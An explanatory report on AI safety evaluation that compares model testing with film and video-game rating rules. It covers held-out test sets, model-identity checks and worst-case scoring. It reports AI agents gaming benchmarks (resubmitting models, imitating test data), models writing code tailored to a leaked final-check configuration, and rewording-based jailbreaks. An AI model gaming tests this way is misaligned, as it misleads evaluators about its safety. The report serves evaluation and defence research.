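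Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because users can switch its reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes tested. The share rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in one of the smaller models but only from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest, where the increase could be due to chance. A model may also work out much of a harmful answer in its visible reasoning before refusing at the end. When Latif and colleagues counted that material too, the rise was clear at every size.

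Some models look safer than they are because they often don't reach a final answer. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate requests, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting every missing answer as safe would have lowered the unsafe rate to 11.7%, even though the model refused no more requests.

### Rewording the request

Latif and colleagues also rewrote harmful requests in 20 styles to look for untested failures. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests but with 91.5% of those rewritten in the most effective style. The second figure is a worst case, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would get a harmful answer. But the low score on the original wording was a poor guide to how the model would respond to the same requests worded differently.

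Tuning can even make untested failures more common. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained a model to give psychologically informed refusals. The tuned model performed well on requests like those in its training, but in a separate test it refused 17% of unsafe requests, down from 59% before tuning. An evaluator who tested only the first kind of request would have reported an improvement.

Tuning can also change how a model responds to new requests. In another experiment, Latif and colleagues retrained VibeThinker-3B with just 30 prompts, half of them harmful. They gave it standing instructions to be safe during training and removed them for the test. On 200 other harmful requests, the share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while the model's mathematics score fell only slightly, from 93.0% to 92.5%.

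This is encouraging because the improvement was in the weights and did not depend on the instructions, but it comes from a single training run on one model. The same AI model scored both the training and the test, and the researchers had checked earlier trial runs against those 200 requests. They had not tested whether the retrained model refused more harmless requests.

### When improvements carry over to unseen tests

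The strongest evidence that tuning can change more than the tested answers comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study done largely at Anthropic. The researchers had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, made-up facts, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs and complying with jailbreaks.

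The agents worked on one failure at a time. They proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its scores and tried again. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, whose test questions the agents never saw. A method got overall credit only if it improved the model on every benchmark, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

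For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark hidden from the agents. The researchers then chose one method per failure and tried it on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, where the gains held. They also used Petri, an automated audit that draws a model into simulated situations over several turns. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. Petri is more convincing than the hidden benchmark because the researchers had used that benchmark, but not Petri, to choose their final methods.

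The number of benchmarks mattered a lot. In a separate experiment, the agents saw scores from only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains instructions meant to hijack the model. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed the gap by 2.0% on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. The researchers found much the same with jailbreaks, where three groups of agents each improved a different benchmark but, on average, made almost no difference on the others.

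A model could easily improve a single jailbreak score by refusing more requests of every kind. One version answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the researchers required at least 58%. On one benchmark, the methods they rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted.

Even with several benchmarks, higher scores stopped predicting safer behavior at some point. The researchers audited four methods for reducing deception, taken from different places in the ranking. On Petri's scale, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the ranking lowered this to 5.4, while the top method lowered it to 5.7. The worst of the four made the model less safe than no training, despite a slightly positive benchmark score. Four methods are too few to establish a general pattern, but a developer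 should not assume that its highest-scoring model is the safest.

The agents sometimes used methods that companies might also use to fit a model to a test. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, and in ten it made training data that imitated a benchmark. The researchers did not report any method from these attempts as a success.

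The results are good evidence that safety tuning can change more than the tested answers. They don't show whether the old behaviour would be easy to bring back, because the researchers did not try to reverse the training or test whether the gains would survive extensive training on other tasks. A model that has stopped deceiving people in many different tests may still be able to deceive them.

### Watching every frame and sampling a few answers

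The BBFC's examiners watch every frame of a film, but an AI evaluator sees a model's answers to perhaps a few thousand requests and has to infer the rest. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that people often send a released model orders of magnitude more requests than its evaluators did.

Even a perfect test result leaves some doubt. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 500 harmful requests, chosen at random from those it will receive in use. If p is its true failure rate, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^500. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.6%. A service that received 100,000 such requests could still give almost 600 harmful answers. This limit may not hold if the test requests are easier than the real ones.

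Models also vary their answers to the same request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five small models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreaks. When they collected one answer to each request, using a setting that always picks the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they collected 10,000 answers to each, using a setting that let the answers vary, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

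Small changes in wording also had large effects. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword the requests without trying to trick the tested models. The most harmful of 25 rewordings of one request raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in eight million to more than one in four. That result is not typical, but a test that used only the original sentence would almost certainly have missed the problem.

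An evaluator may never see the answer that later causes harm, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the worst behaviour found in a test as a lower limit on how badly a model could behave.

### Why changed answers can be enough

A developer that runs a closed service has a good reply to much of this. Its users receive the model's answers but not its weights. If the model used to explain how to make a poison and now refuses however they ask, the service is safer for them, whatever knowledge remains inside the model. Rating boards defend cuts to violent films in much the same way.

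The reply is strongest for harms from ordinary use. Someone who asks once for medical advice, or mentions suicidal thoughts, benefits directly if the model gives dangerous answers a tenth as often, even though a researcher could bring the old behaviour back by altering the weights.

It is weaker when one harmful answer is enough and the user will keep trying. The operator of a closed service could notice the repeated attempts and block the account. The developer of a downloadable model can't, because it doesn't see what people do with their copies.

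Attackers still get past the safeguards on closed services. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a competition whose entrants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products. The paper also reports that developers have greatly increased the effort needed to break their safeguards, which is a benefit even if determined attackers sometimes succeed.

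Users of a closed service also depend on the developer not to undo the improvement. They can't retrain the model, but the developer can, and may do so to make it better at something else. Without any attacker involved, OLMo 3's Instruct model became twice as likely to give unsafe answers on AILuminate between its first stage of tuning and its final version.

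## Tying a certificate to one version and disclosing what was changed

A safety score for an early version of OLMo 3's Instruct model would have been a poor guide to the safety of the version its developers released. The American ratings board faces the same problem when a studio re-edits a film, so it ties each rating to one specific cut.

### The American rules on versions

The board's rules date from July 2020 and still seem to be current. CARA's *Film Submissions for Ratings*, which was online in April 2026, refers film-makers who want to appeal to page 12 of the rules, the same page that covers appeals in the 2020 edition.

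A distributor may use a rating only for the version the raters watched. Every copy it shows or sells in the United States must be identical to that version and carry its certificate number. CARA may keep a copy to compare with later versions, or to check that cinemas are showing the version it rated. If the distributor appeals, it must first screen the film for the raters so they can confirm it is the version they rated. A CARA representative then keeps that copy until the hearing.

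A distributor that re-edits a film before release can surrender the old certificate and get a new one. After release, the old rating stands, and CARA can only issue an additional rating for the new version. If the two ratings differ, the distributor must withdraw the first version from every American cinema before it shows the second. CARA considers 90 days between the withdrawal and the new showing long enough to prevent confusion. Its head can allow a shorter gap, depending on how many cinemas showed the first version and how heavily the distributor advertised it. Two versions with the same rating can run at the same time.

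The new version's title must distinguish it from the original, and its advertising must state that it contains different material. The Motion Picture Association's *Advertising Administration Rules* (2025) require a similar notice on the packaging of an unrated version. They also prohibit the distributor from disparaging the original rating, presumably to discourage it from marketing the uncut film as one that censors tried to stop.

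A distributor that breaks these rules can lose the film's rating and have to withdraw all rated copies. After a hearing, the association can also suspend the distributor from the rating system for up to 90 days. An independent company can release its films unrated, but CARA notes that most cinemas prefer rated films, so a suspension could be costly.

### *The King's Speech*

*The King's Speech* (2010), a drama about George VI's stammer, was rated R in American cinemas for a few swear words. In February 2011, two days before the Oscars, the MPAA announced a PG-13 rating for a second version. The distributor, the Weinstein Company, had muted the swear words, according to a source quoted in *MPAA awards PG-13 rating to alternative version of 'The King's Speech'* (Sperling, 2011).

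The association and the cinema owners waived the 90-day gap because the company promised a new advertising campaign that would make the change clear. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the PG-13 version was due to replace the R-rated version on 1,000 screens on 1 April.

The rule against showing both versions left adults with fewer chances to hear the king swear. Harvey Weinstein, the company's co-founder, wrote in *The King's Speech PG-13* (2011) that the company had to "switch out the original" to comply. Colin Firth, who played the king, opposed the change and thought the swearing served a purpose. The new version had only modest ticket sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG-13 'King's Speech' draws mild business*.

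The notice in the advertising told parents that the PG-13 version was different, but it didn't have to tell them how. The Associated Press noted that the company had not said what it edited.

### *The House That Jack Built*

In November 2018, IFC Films showed an uncut version of Lars von Trier's serial-killer film *The House That Jack Built* in more than 100 American cinemas for one night. An R-rated version was due less than three weeks later. The association said that IFC had broken the rules by not obtaining a waiver and might face sanctions, according to TheWrap's *Lars von Trier's 'The House That Jack Built'*.

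IFC had also planned to release the uncut version online on the same day as the R-rated one. It postponed the uncut release to June 2019, although the two versions differed in length by only about four minutes, according to /Film's *'House That Jack Built' Director's Cut Release Pushed To 2019* (2018).

In a statement in The Playlist's *IFC Films Defends One-Night Screenings Of Lars von Trier's 'Jack'* (2018), IFC said it had received no written notice of sanctions and did not believe a one-day screening broke the rules. Under the 2020 rules, a distributor has "exhibited" a film only if it has run for at least seven consecutive days. If the 2018 rules had the same definition, IFC may have been right, because one night would not have counted.

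The dispute ended that December with a joint statement, reproduced in Melon Farmers' *MPAA News* (2018). IFC acknowledged confusion about the rating and promised to work with CARA to avoid more. Neither side mentioned a penalty, but the threat of one had delayed the uncut version by about six months.

A rule about AI versions would need to define "release" just as carefully. Otherwise a developer could offer an untested version to a few thousand customers as a "preview" and argue that it had not released it.

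### What the British board publishes

The BBFC tells the public more about individual cuts than CARA does. According to its entry for *Spectre* (2015), the distributor showed it an unfinished version of the James Bond film and learned that a 15 was likely. The company could get the 12A it wanted by reducing a scene of violence and another showing the aftermath of a violent act. It made both changes, and the finished film got the 12A.

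For a 2012 trailer, the BBFC published a notice that the distributor had removed the sight of someone being tortured with electricity to get a 12A. The BBFC also stated that "an uncut 15 classification was available", so readers could tell that the cut was voluntary.

The notices can also record failed attempts to get a lower rating. According to one from June 2025, copied by Melon Farmers, the distributor of an Indian film removed a scene of sexual threat and some bloody violence to get a 12A, but the cut film was still rated 15.

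Under the policy on its advice viewings page, the BBFC notes significant changes that appear to follow its advice. The policy does not cover changes a studio makes before the board sees any version. The board keeps no copy of the version it sees for advice, so it can describe what changed but can't measure it later. CARA may keep every version it receives, but it treats its discussions with distributors as confidential. Combining CARA's archive with the BBFC's notices would be better than either system alone.

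### Content left on the disc

These film rules assume that anything cut from a film is no longer in it. The makers of the video game *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* instead left a sex scene on the disc and blocked players from reaching it.

In September 2004, Rockstar Games and its parent company, Take-Two, submitted *San Andreas* to the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which rates video games in the United States. The ESRB relied mainly on a questionnaire and video footage from the publisher. The companies did not mention an interactive sex game in the code, or images that could make female characters appear nude. Nobody could reach this material in normal play. The ESRB's published rules did not then require companies to disclose such content, according to the *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency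 that polices deceptive advertising.

The ESRB rated the game M, for players aged 17 and over. The companies released the PlayStation 2 version in October 2004 and the PC version on 7 June 2005. Two days later, enthusiasts published a program called "Hot Coffee" that unlocked the sex game on PCs. Console players found ways to reach it too.

On 20 July the ESRB revoked the game's M rating and re-rated it AO, for adults only. Most retailers refused to sell it with that rating. The companies had to relabel or recall their stock, and they offered a patch that disabled the scene. In September they released a new M-rated version without the hidden material. Take-Two put the cost of returned copies at $24.5 million, according to the FTC.

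The FTC then accused both companies of deceiving consumers by advertising the M rating without revealing that the disc held unrated content that could change it. BetaNews' *FTC 'Hot Coffee' Investigation Complete* (2006) reports that the FTC gave the settlement final approval in July 2006. Under its terms, the companies must disclose content relevant to a rating on the packaging and in advertisements, unless they have already told the rating board about it. They also had to set up a system for reviewing all the content in a game before submitting it. Each violation of the order could cost up to $11,000.

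The ESRB also changed its rules. It told publishers, in an email obtained by the trade publication Gamasutra, that "coding around" a scene did not make the scene irrelevant to the rating. Publishers had to remove such content from the disc or disclose it. The board also asked them to check every game released since September 2004 and report any hidden content by 9 January 2006. It later raised the maximum fine for failing to disclose content to $1 million.

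ESRB president Patricia Vance told a US Senate committee that no rating system could have discovered the scene before release (*Testimony of ESRB President Patricia Vance Before the U.S. Senate Committee*, 2006). She was defending an organisation under heavy criticism. Raters who saw only the publisher's footage could not have found the scene. But enthusiasts unlocked it within two days of getting the PC version, so experts with the game's files and enough time might well have found it before release.

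Publishers must still disclose "locked out" content, according to the ESRB's *Ratings Process*, and testers may play a game after release to check the publisher's disclosures. The board can quickly correct the rating of a game sold online, but correcting it on physical copies is much harder. Developers of AI models have a similar problem with weights that people have already downloaded.

### Remove the ability or disclose it

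Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests works around its ability to fulfill them, but that ability usually remains in the weights. The model is therefore more like the *San Andreas* disc than a cut film.

If the ESRB's rule applied to AI models, a developer would have to either keep the dangerous ability out of the weights, which filtering the training data can partly achieve, or report what the model can do without its refusals. For that report, the developer could test a helpful-only version or a copy retrained to be as capable as possible, like the one OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss.

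The comparison with *San Andreas* is limited because nobody writes a model's abilities one by one. Rockstar had a way to know about the hidden game because a programmer wrote it, but an AI developer may not know that its model can help with a particular crime. A duty to disclose known abilities would therefore reward developers who didn't look for them. The FTC's requirement to review a product before submitting it is a better starting point because it obliges a company to look.

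### Fingerprints for model weights

CARA can keep a copy of a film and compare it with another version by playing them side by side. Files of model weights are even easier to compare, because a hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character fingerprint. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

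If an evaluator records the fingerprint of the weights it tests, anyone who downloads the model can compute the fingerprint of their copy and compare the two. This would have exposed the difference between the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on LMArena and the one it released, provided somebody had checked that the recorded fingerprint matched the model Meta entered. Without that check, a company could submit one model and report the fingerprint of another.

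A useful record would also include fingerprints of the standing instructions, the filters and the test settings.

CARA's demand for identical copies would be too strict for AI models. Companies often save memory by storing weights less precisely, known as quantisation, which changes the fingerprint completely but may barely affect the answers. Developers also need to update a filter quickly when someone discovers a way past it, and requiring a full new evaluation for each update might leave users unprotected for weeks. Developers should therefore explain any change that alters the fingerprint, but run new tests only if the change could matter.

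### Checking a model behind an online service

Users of an online service can't compute a fingerprint of the model because they never receive its weights. They can only compare answers, which is difficult because the same model often gives different answers to the same prompt.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) proposed a solution in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts to the online service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and measures whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. The measure they recommend is called the maximum mean discrepancy:

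MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two from the service, and E means the average over many such pairs. The function k scores how similar two answers are, for instance by counting the positions where their characters match. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, and the result is zero, apart from random variation.

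The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a range of changes to a model, using an average of only ten answers per prompt. In the summer of 2024 the researchers tried it on 31 commercial offerings of Meta's Llama models, counting each model from each provider separately. Eleven of the 31 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Quantisation could cause such differences, so this doesn't prove that any provider was cheating or that its version was less safe. But customers could not assume that a safety evaluation of Meta's weights applied to the service they used.

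An identity test is less sensitive to the changes that matter most for safety. Suppose k is 1 if two answers are both refusals or both harmful, and 0 otherwise. If the trusted copy gives harmful answers with probability p and the service with probability q, the formula simplifies to 2(p − q)². A rise in harmful answers from 2% to 6% gives only 0.0032. If k instead compares whether answers open with an apology, a rise in apologies from 20% to 80% gives 0.72. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a tester would need around 400 answers from each source in the first case but only about ten in the second. A short test could therefore miss a tripling in the rate of harmful answers.

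A dishonest provider can also try to evade the test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined providers that quantise a model or send only some requests to a cheaper one. The researchers often had trouble detecting this from text alone. They had more success with the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, but many services don't reveal them. They also discuss secure hardware that can certify which program and weights it is running.

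When an API provides those probabilities, frequent checks for changes to the model can be cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly requested a single token and tracked the average probabilities. They could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

These methods need a baseline. For a closed model, an evaluator could save a large set of answers during the official test and repeat some of the prompts every week. The evaluator would use the saved answers as CARA uses the copy it keeps. The evaluator should keep the prompts secret, because a provider that recognised them could send them to the original model and everyone else's requests to a different one.

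### What the law requires after a change

Identity checks can reveal that a model has changed, but someone still has to decide when a change requires a new safety report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. In that report, large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also describe in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Each developer therefore sets its own threshold, though publicly, much as if a film distributor could decide for itself whether a re-edit needed a new rating.

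New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). California allows 15 days for most incidents. These reports can reveal a failure that testing missed, but only after something has gone wrong.

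The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to CARA's version rules. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the chapter agrees to send the EU's AI Office a report before releasing a model with systemic risk. The report must describe the versions the company offers, including differences in their risks and protections. The company must update the report if a change undermines the case for the model's safety, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. The AI Office receives the full report, but the public may see only a summary or nothing.

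None of these rules specifically requires a developer to publish how many variants it tested or what it changed after a poor result, so a developer could comply with all of them and still report only the best of ten attempts.

### A possible disclosure record

The following proposal for a fuller record is an inference from the film and game rules and from the known ways of fitting a model to a test. No regulator has adopted it.

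| Entry | What the developer would disclose | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Fingerprints of the weights, instructions and filters, and the test settings | A released product that differs from the tested one |
| Variants tried | The number of variants run on the same evaluation, with all their scores | A pass that may be due to luck |
| Changes after a failed test | What the developer changed, and whether the model later passed a test it had not trained for | Tuning aimed only at the failed items |
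| Safeguards during testing | Results with filters and refusals in place, and without them where possible | Dangerous abilities hidden by a thin layer of protection |
| Differences by market | Languages, countries and products with different answers or protections | A good result that doesn't apply to some users |

The number of variants would be especially easy to report. In the earlier example of a test with 500 requests, a passing score would look much less impressive to a reader who knew that the developer had tried ten variants, because one of them could easily have passed by chance.

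The record should cover only the versions that the developer tested on the reported evaluation. A company may save thousands of intermediate versions while training a model, and readers would learn little from a list of all of them.

The entry on failed tests would often describe responsible behaviour. If a developer finds that its model explains how to make a poison, it should fix the problem, and the record would show that it did. A reader would want to know whether the developer then checked the repair with new requests. The BBFC similarly reports cuts in its notices without accusing the distributor of anything.

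Developers would reasonably worry that a public record of changes could help criminals find a model's weaknesses. The BBFC can tell people that a shot of electrical torture was cut from a trailer without showing them the shot. An AI developer could similarly disclose that it had corrected answers about toxic chemicals, and give the exact prompts only to an auditor.

The developer could also lie, as Wes Craven did when he claimed to have only one take. Keeping the weights and test results of every variant in the record would make lying riskier, because an auditor could later rerun the tests.

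Requiring developers to publish every failure might discourage testing, because the easiest way to keep a clean record is to run fewer tests. CARA avoids this problem because a distributor must submit the whole film to get a rating. A disclosure rule for AI would need a similar requirement, with a minimum set of tests that every developer must run before release, whatever results it expects.

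## Tests that are hard to pass by surface changes

Requiring every developer to run the same minimum set of tests achieves little if developers know the questions, because they can tune a model to those questions and change little else. Evaluators can make this harder by keeping some questions private, or by asking the same question in several wordings and scoring the model on its worst answer.

### Private items from the same pool

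An evaluator can publish one set of test items and keep another private as a held-out test. If a model does much worse on the private set, it has probably overfitted to the public one.

Comparing a model's scores on old and new prompts works only if both sets are equally hard. The guard model Qwen3Guard-8B scored lower on new prompts, but the drop was hard to interpret because those prompts were also better disguised. The evaluator can avoid this problem by writing all the prompts first and then dividing them at random.

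*AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark built this way by MLCommons, an industry consortium. It has a practice set and an official set, each with 12,000 prompts drawn at random from the same pool. Developers can ask for the practice set, a tenth of which is public, but MLCommons keeps the official set confidential.

Suppose an evaluator writes 1,000 harmful requests, publishes a random half and keeps the rest private. A model complies with 25 of the 500 public requests (5%) and 60 of the 500 private ones (12%). To check whether chance could explain the gap, the evaluator divides it by its standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce:

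z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ is the public failure rate (0.05), p₂ is the private failure rate (0.12), and p is the failure rate for the two sets combined (85 out of 1,000, or 0.085). Each set has 500 items, so n₁ and n₂ are both 500. The standard error is about 0.0176, so z is 0.07 / 0.0176, or about 4. If the model were equally likely to fail on either set, a gap this large would occur less than once in 10,000 tests.

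A smaller gap could easily go unnoticed. With 40 private failures instead of 60, z would be about 1.9, just below the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. With two sets of 12,000 prompts, researchers could detect a gap as small as about 0.6 percentage points at similar failure rates.

The formula assumes that the items are independent. If each set consisted of 125 requests, each in four near-identical wordings that always succeeded or failed together, z would fall to about 2. The evaluator should also keep all the wordings of a request in the same set, so that a developer can't learn a private item from a public version of it.

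### What a gap shows

When z is 4 and the evaluator divided the items at random, a difference in difficulty is very unlikely to explain the gap. The developer may have trained the model on the public items or filtered them. The items may also have entered the training data by accident, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, so a gap does not prove that anyone cheated.

Finding the cause requires examining the individual failures. Gallego did this for the 14 graphics programs that had become too specialised. Nine favoured the configurations used in the search, two gave wrong results outside them, and three relied on a strategy that suited only the data or sizes tested.

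The private failure rate is a better guide to the model's safety than the gap between the public and private rates. In the example, 12% is well over a 5% limit, so the evaluator should fail the model whatever caused the gap. The private rate is also useful when a developer has submitted the luckiest of many variants. A variant with a true failure rate of 6% might score 5% on the public set. Comparing 500 public items with 500 private ones would rarely detect a gap that small, but the variant's earlier luck would not help it on the private set.

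A model can also do equally well on both sets and still be unsafe. The same people usually write all the items, so both sets have the same style and omit the same kinds of request. In Chen and colleagues' results for prompt injection, a large gain on one benchmark did not carry over to two others. An evaluator therefore also needs at least one test from a different source.

MLCommons also has a rule discouraging techniques that are likely to raise the score without making the model safer, according to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024). It may exclude those who use them, and it can publish statements correcting the public record.

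### How private items wear out

A private test set becomes less useful each time a developer learns a result from it, because the developer can adjust the model and try again. By Gallego's formula, the worst-case error on a 500-item test is about 20 percentage points after 50 yes-or-no results, twice the error after ten. An exact count of failures out of 500 can give the developer as much information as nine yes-or-no answers. Evaluators can make a private set last longer by telling developers only whether they passed and by limiting the number of attempts.

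Private items can also leak. To test a model behind an online service, the evaluator usually has to send the prompts to the company's servers. Even a description of the test may reveal too much. Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally revealed the configuration reserved for the final check, and some of the AI models wrote code specifically for it. Gallego repeated the searches with and without that information, and all four cases disappeared without it. On one task, GPT-5.5's program ran 2.3 times as fast as the original in the final check when the model had the configuration, but only 0.7 times as fast when it did not.

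*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks to see which could still tell the best models apart. Nearly half could barely do so, and the four with private test data did no better than the 56 with public data. Four benchmarks are too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. The best models may also get similar scores because they have all mastered the task. The paper recommends larger test sets, regular changes to the hidden items, and rules set in advance for when to retire a benchmark.

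Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a test is any good. OpenAI's engineers could find the flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them. The MLCommons paper acknowledges that hidden tests may reduce trust and suggests, among other things, publishing prompts after a delay, such as six months. By then the evaluator could have replaced them in the test, and critics could examine the prompts behind earlier results.

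### Scoring a group of variants by its worst member

In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) propose a test on which a developer gains nothing by swapping one wording for another. The paper concerns recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos that a social media platform shows people. British and European regulators increasingly treat safety scores as evidence that platforms comply with the law. A platform could improve its score by rewording or recaptioning harmful posts so that an automatic detector misses them, but users would still see as much harmful material as before.

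To prevent this, the auditor publishes a list of variants and groups those with the same meaning into classes. One class, for example, contains four sentences expressing hatred of women, each with a different verb, such as "despise" or "detest". Every variant receives the highest harm score of any member of its class, so swapping one for another in the same class can't improve the platform's result. Film ratings can work similarly. A single "crap" made *Smallfoot* a PG, however mild the rest of the film was.

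The method also puts a ceiling on the amount of harmful material, using these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | One variant of a piece of content |
| x(v) | The share of all recommendations that go to variant v |
| m(v) | The detector's harm score for v, from 0 to 1 |
| E(v) | The highest detector score in v's class |
| M | The measured score, which is the sum of x(v) × E(v) over all variants |
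| L | The share of recommendations in classes that the auditor has labelled harmful |
| H | The share of recommendations that are truly harmful |
| α | The lowest value of E(v) in any class labelled harmful |
| η | The largest possible share of recommendations whose true harm differs from the class label |
| τ | The audit budget, meaning the highest M that still passes |

The proof is short:

1. Every variant in a class labelled harmful has an E(v) of at least α.
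2. Recommendations from those classes therefore add at least α × L to the measured score. The other recommendations cannot subtract anything, so α × L ≤ M, which means L ≤ M/α.
3. The auditor's labels may be wrong, but for no more than η of the recommendations. The truly harmful share is therefore at most L + η.

Together these steps give the bound:

H ≤ (1/α) × M + η

A platform passes the audit if M is at most τ, so the harmful share on any passing platform is at most τ/α + η, whatever mixture of the listed variants it shows.

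Burnat and Davidson illustrate the bound with invented data. Each of three harmful classes has an original that the detector scores between 0.85 and 0.95 and a disguised variant that it scores between 0.10 and 0.15. All the labels are correct, so η is 0. With α at 0.85 and a budget of 0.20, the ceiling is 0.20/0.85, or 0.235.

If the auditor scored each variant directly, the lowest score for harmful content would be 0.10 and the ceiling would be 0.20/0.10, or 2.0. A share can't be larger than 1, so a platform could recommend nothing but disguised harmful posts and still pass.

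The researchers also calculated what a platform would do if it wanted the most engagement it could get within the budget of 0.20.

| Scoring method | Harmful share the platform would choose | Guaranteed ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Each variant directly | 100% | None |
| Average score in the class | 14.6% | 42.1% |
| Worst score in the class | 7.4% | 23.5% |

Giving every variant in a class the average score also removes the benefit of swapping variants, but the average can be lower than the worst known variant's score. Burnat and Davidson prove that the worst known variant's score is the lowest shared score that avoids this problem.

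They repeated the comparison on 500 randomly generated catalogues. The platform's best strategy was entirely harmful under direct scoring and, on average, 11.6% harmful under worst-in-class scoring. None of these figures come from a real platform, so they illustrate the weakness and the repair but don't measure how often platforms exploit the weakness.

### The same idea with a chatbot

Suppose, in an example that is not from the paper, that an evaluator has ten harmful requests, each in three wordings, and users make all ten equally often. The developer has tuned the chatbot to refuse the original wordings. The evaluator sends every wording many times and records how often the answer is harmful.

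| Request | Original wording | Rewording A | Rewording B | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 to 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An evaluator who used only the original wordings would report a perfect score. The average over all 30 wordings is 5.7%, which might still look acceptable, but the average of the worst results is 17%.

To apply the bound, the evaluator can treat a request as harmful if the chatbot will help with at least one wording of it. Then α is 0.80 and the ceiling is 0.17/0.80, or about 21%, which is close to the true share of 20% (two requests out of ten).

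The developer could persuade the evaluator to add more wordings that the chatbot already refuses, which would lower the 5.7% average but leave the worst results unchanged. The worst result is relevant even though a chatbot's users choose the wording themselves, whereas a platform chooses which variant of a post to show. Someone who wants a recipe for poison can try several wordings until one works.

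### Wordings outside the list

Suppose the chatbot will also help with request 3, but only if the user writes it as a poem, and the evaluator's list contains no poems. The true share is now 30%, above the calculated ceiling of 21%. The theorem still holds, because the correct α is now 0 and no ceiling exists, but the evaluator cannot tell this from the results.

Burnat and Davidson's guarantee does not cover new variants. They also warn about harmful classes where the detector scores every variant low. If one such class reduces α to 0.05, the ceiling at a budget of 0.20 becomes 4. They advise auditors to report that class separately as uncertified until the detector improves.

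Wordings missing from a test's list are a serious weakness when testing chatbots, because users can keep inventing new ones. An evaluator who had left out the most effective of Latif and colleagues' 20 styles would have judged Qwen2.5-1.5B far too favourably.

Publishing the list also lets a developer tune a chatbot to refuse exactly those wordings. The evaluator could instead publish the rules for deciding which wordings are equivalent and keep some of the wordings private. Gallego similarly concludes that a private check remains valid only if developers can't list all the possibilities in advance.

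### Who decides what has the same meaning

In Burnat and Davidson's method, the auditor decides which variants belong together. The auditor lists the features that must stay the same, such as the group a hateful post attacks, then has people check pairs of variants and sets a minimum confidence for accepting a match.

If A matches B and B matches C, all three go into the same class. The last variant in a long chain of small changes may therefore mean something quite different from the first. A parent's question about which cleaning products are dangerous together could gradually turn into a request for instructions on making a toxic gas. For this reason, Burnat and Davidson recommend publishing the length of the longest chain in each class and the confidence of its weakest match.

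A stricter definition of "same meaning" can also weaken the guarantee. In a small example with six variants, raising the minimum confidence from 0.70 to 0.90 separated the low-scoring variant from the rest of its harmful class, which reduced α from 0.85 to 0.10. At a budget of 0.20, the ceiling would rise from 0.235 to 2.0. A looser definition risks mixing harmless and harmful variants, which increases the error, η.

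Companies would have a strong interest in influencing these decisions. The paper's guarantee does not cover lobbying over the definition, but the paper recommends also publishing the results under a stricter definition, so that readers can see whether a pass depended on one debatable choice.

The auditor needs an error limit for every variant, because η can be large even when the people checking labels agree closely on average. A platform could put all its recommendations into the few variants they labelled wrongly. If the limit is 0.18 and α is 0.90, the ceiling at a budget of 0.20 is 0.20/0.90 + 0.18, or about 0.40.

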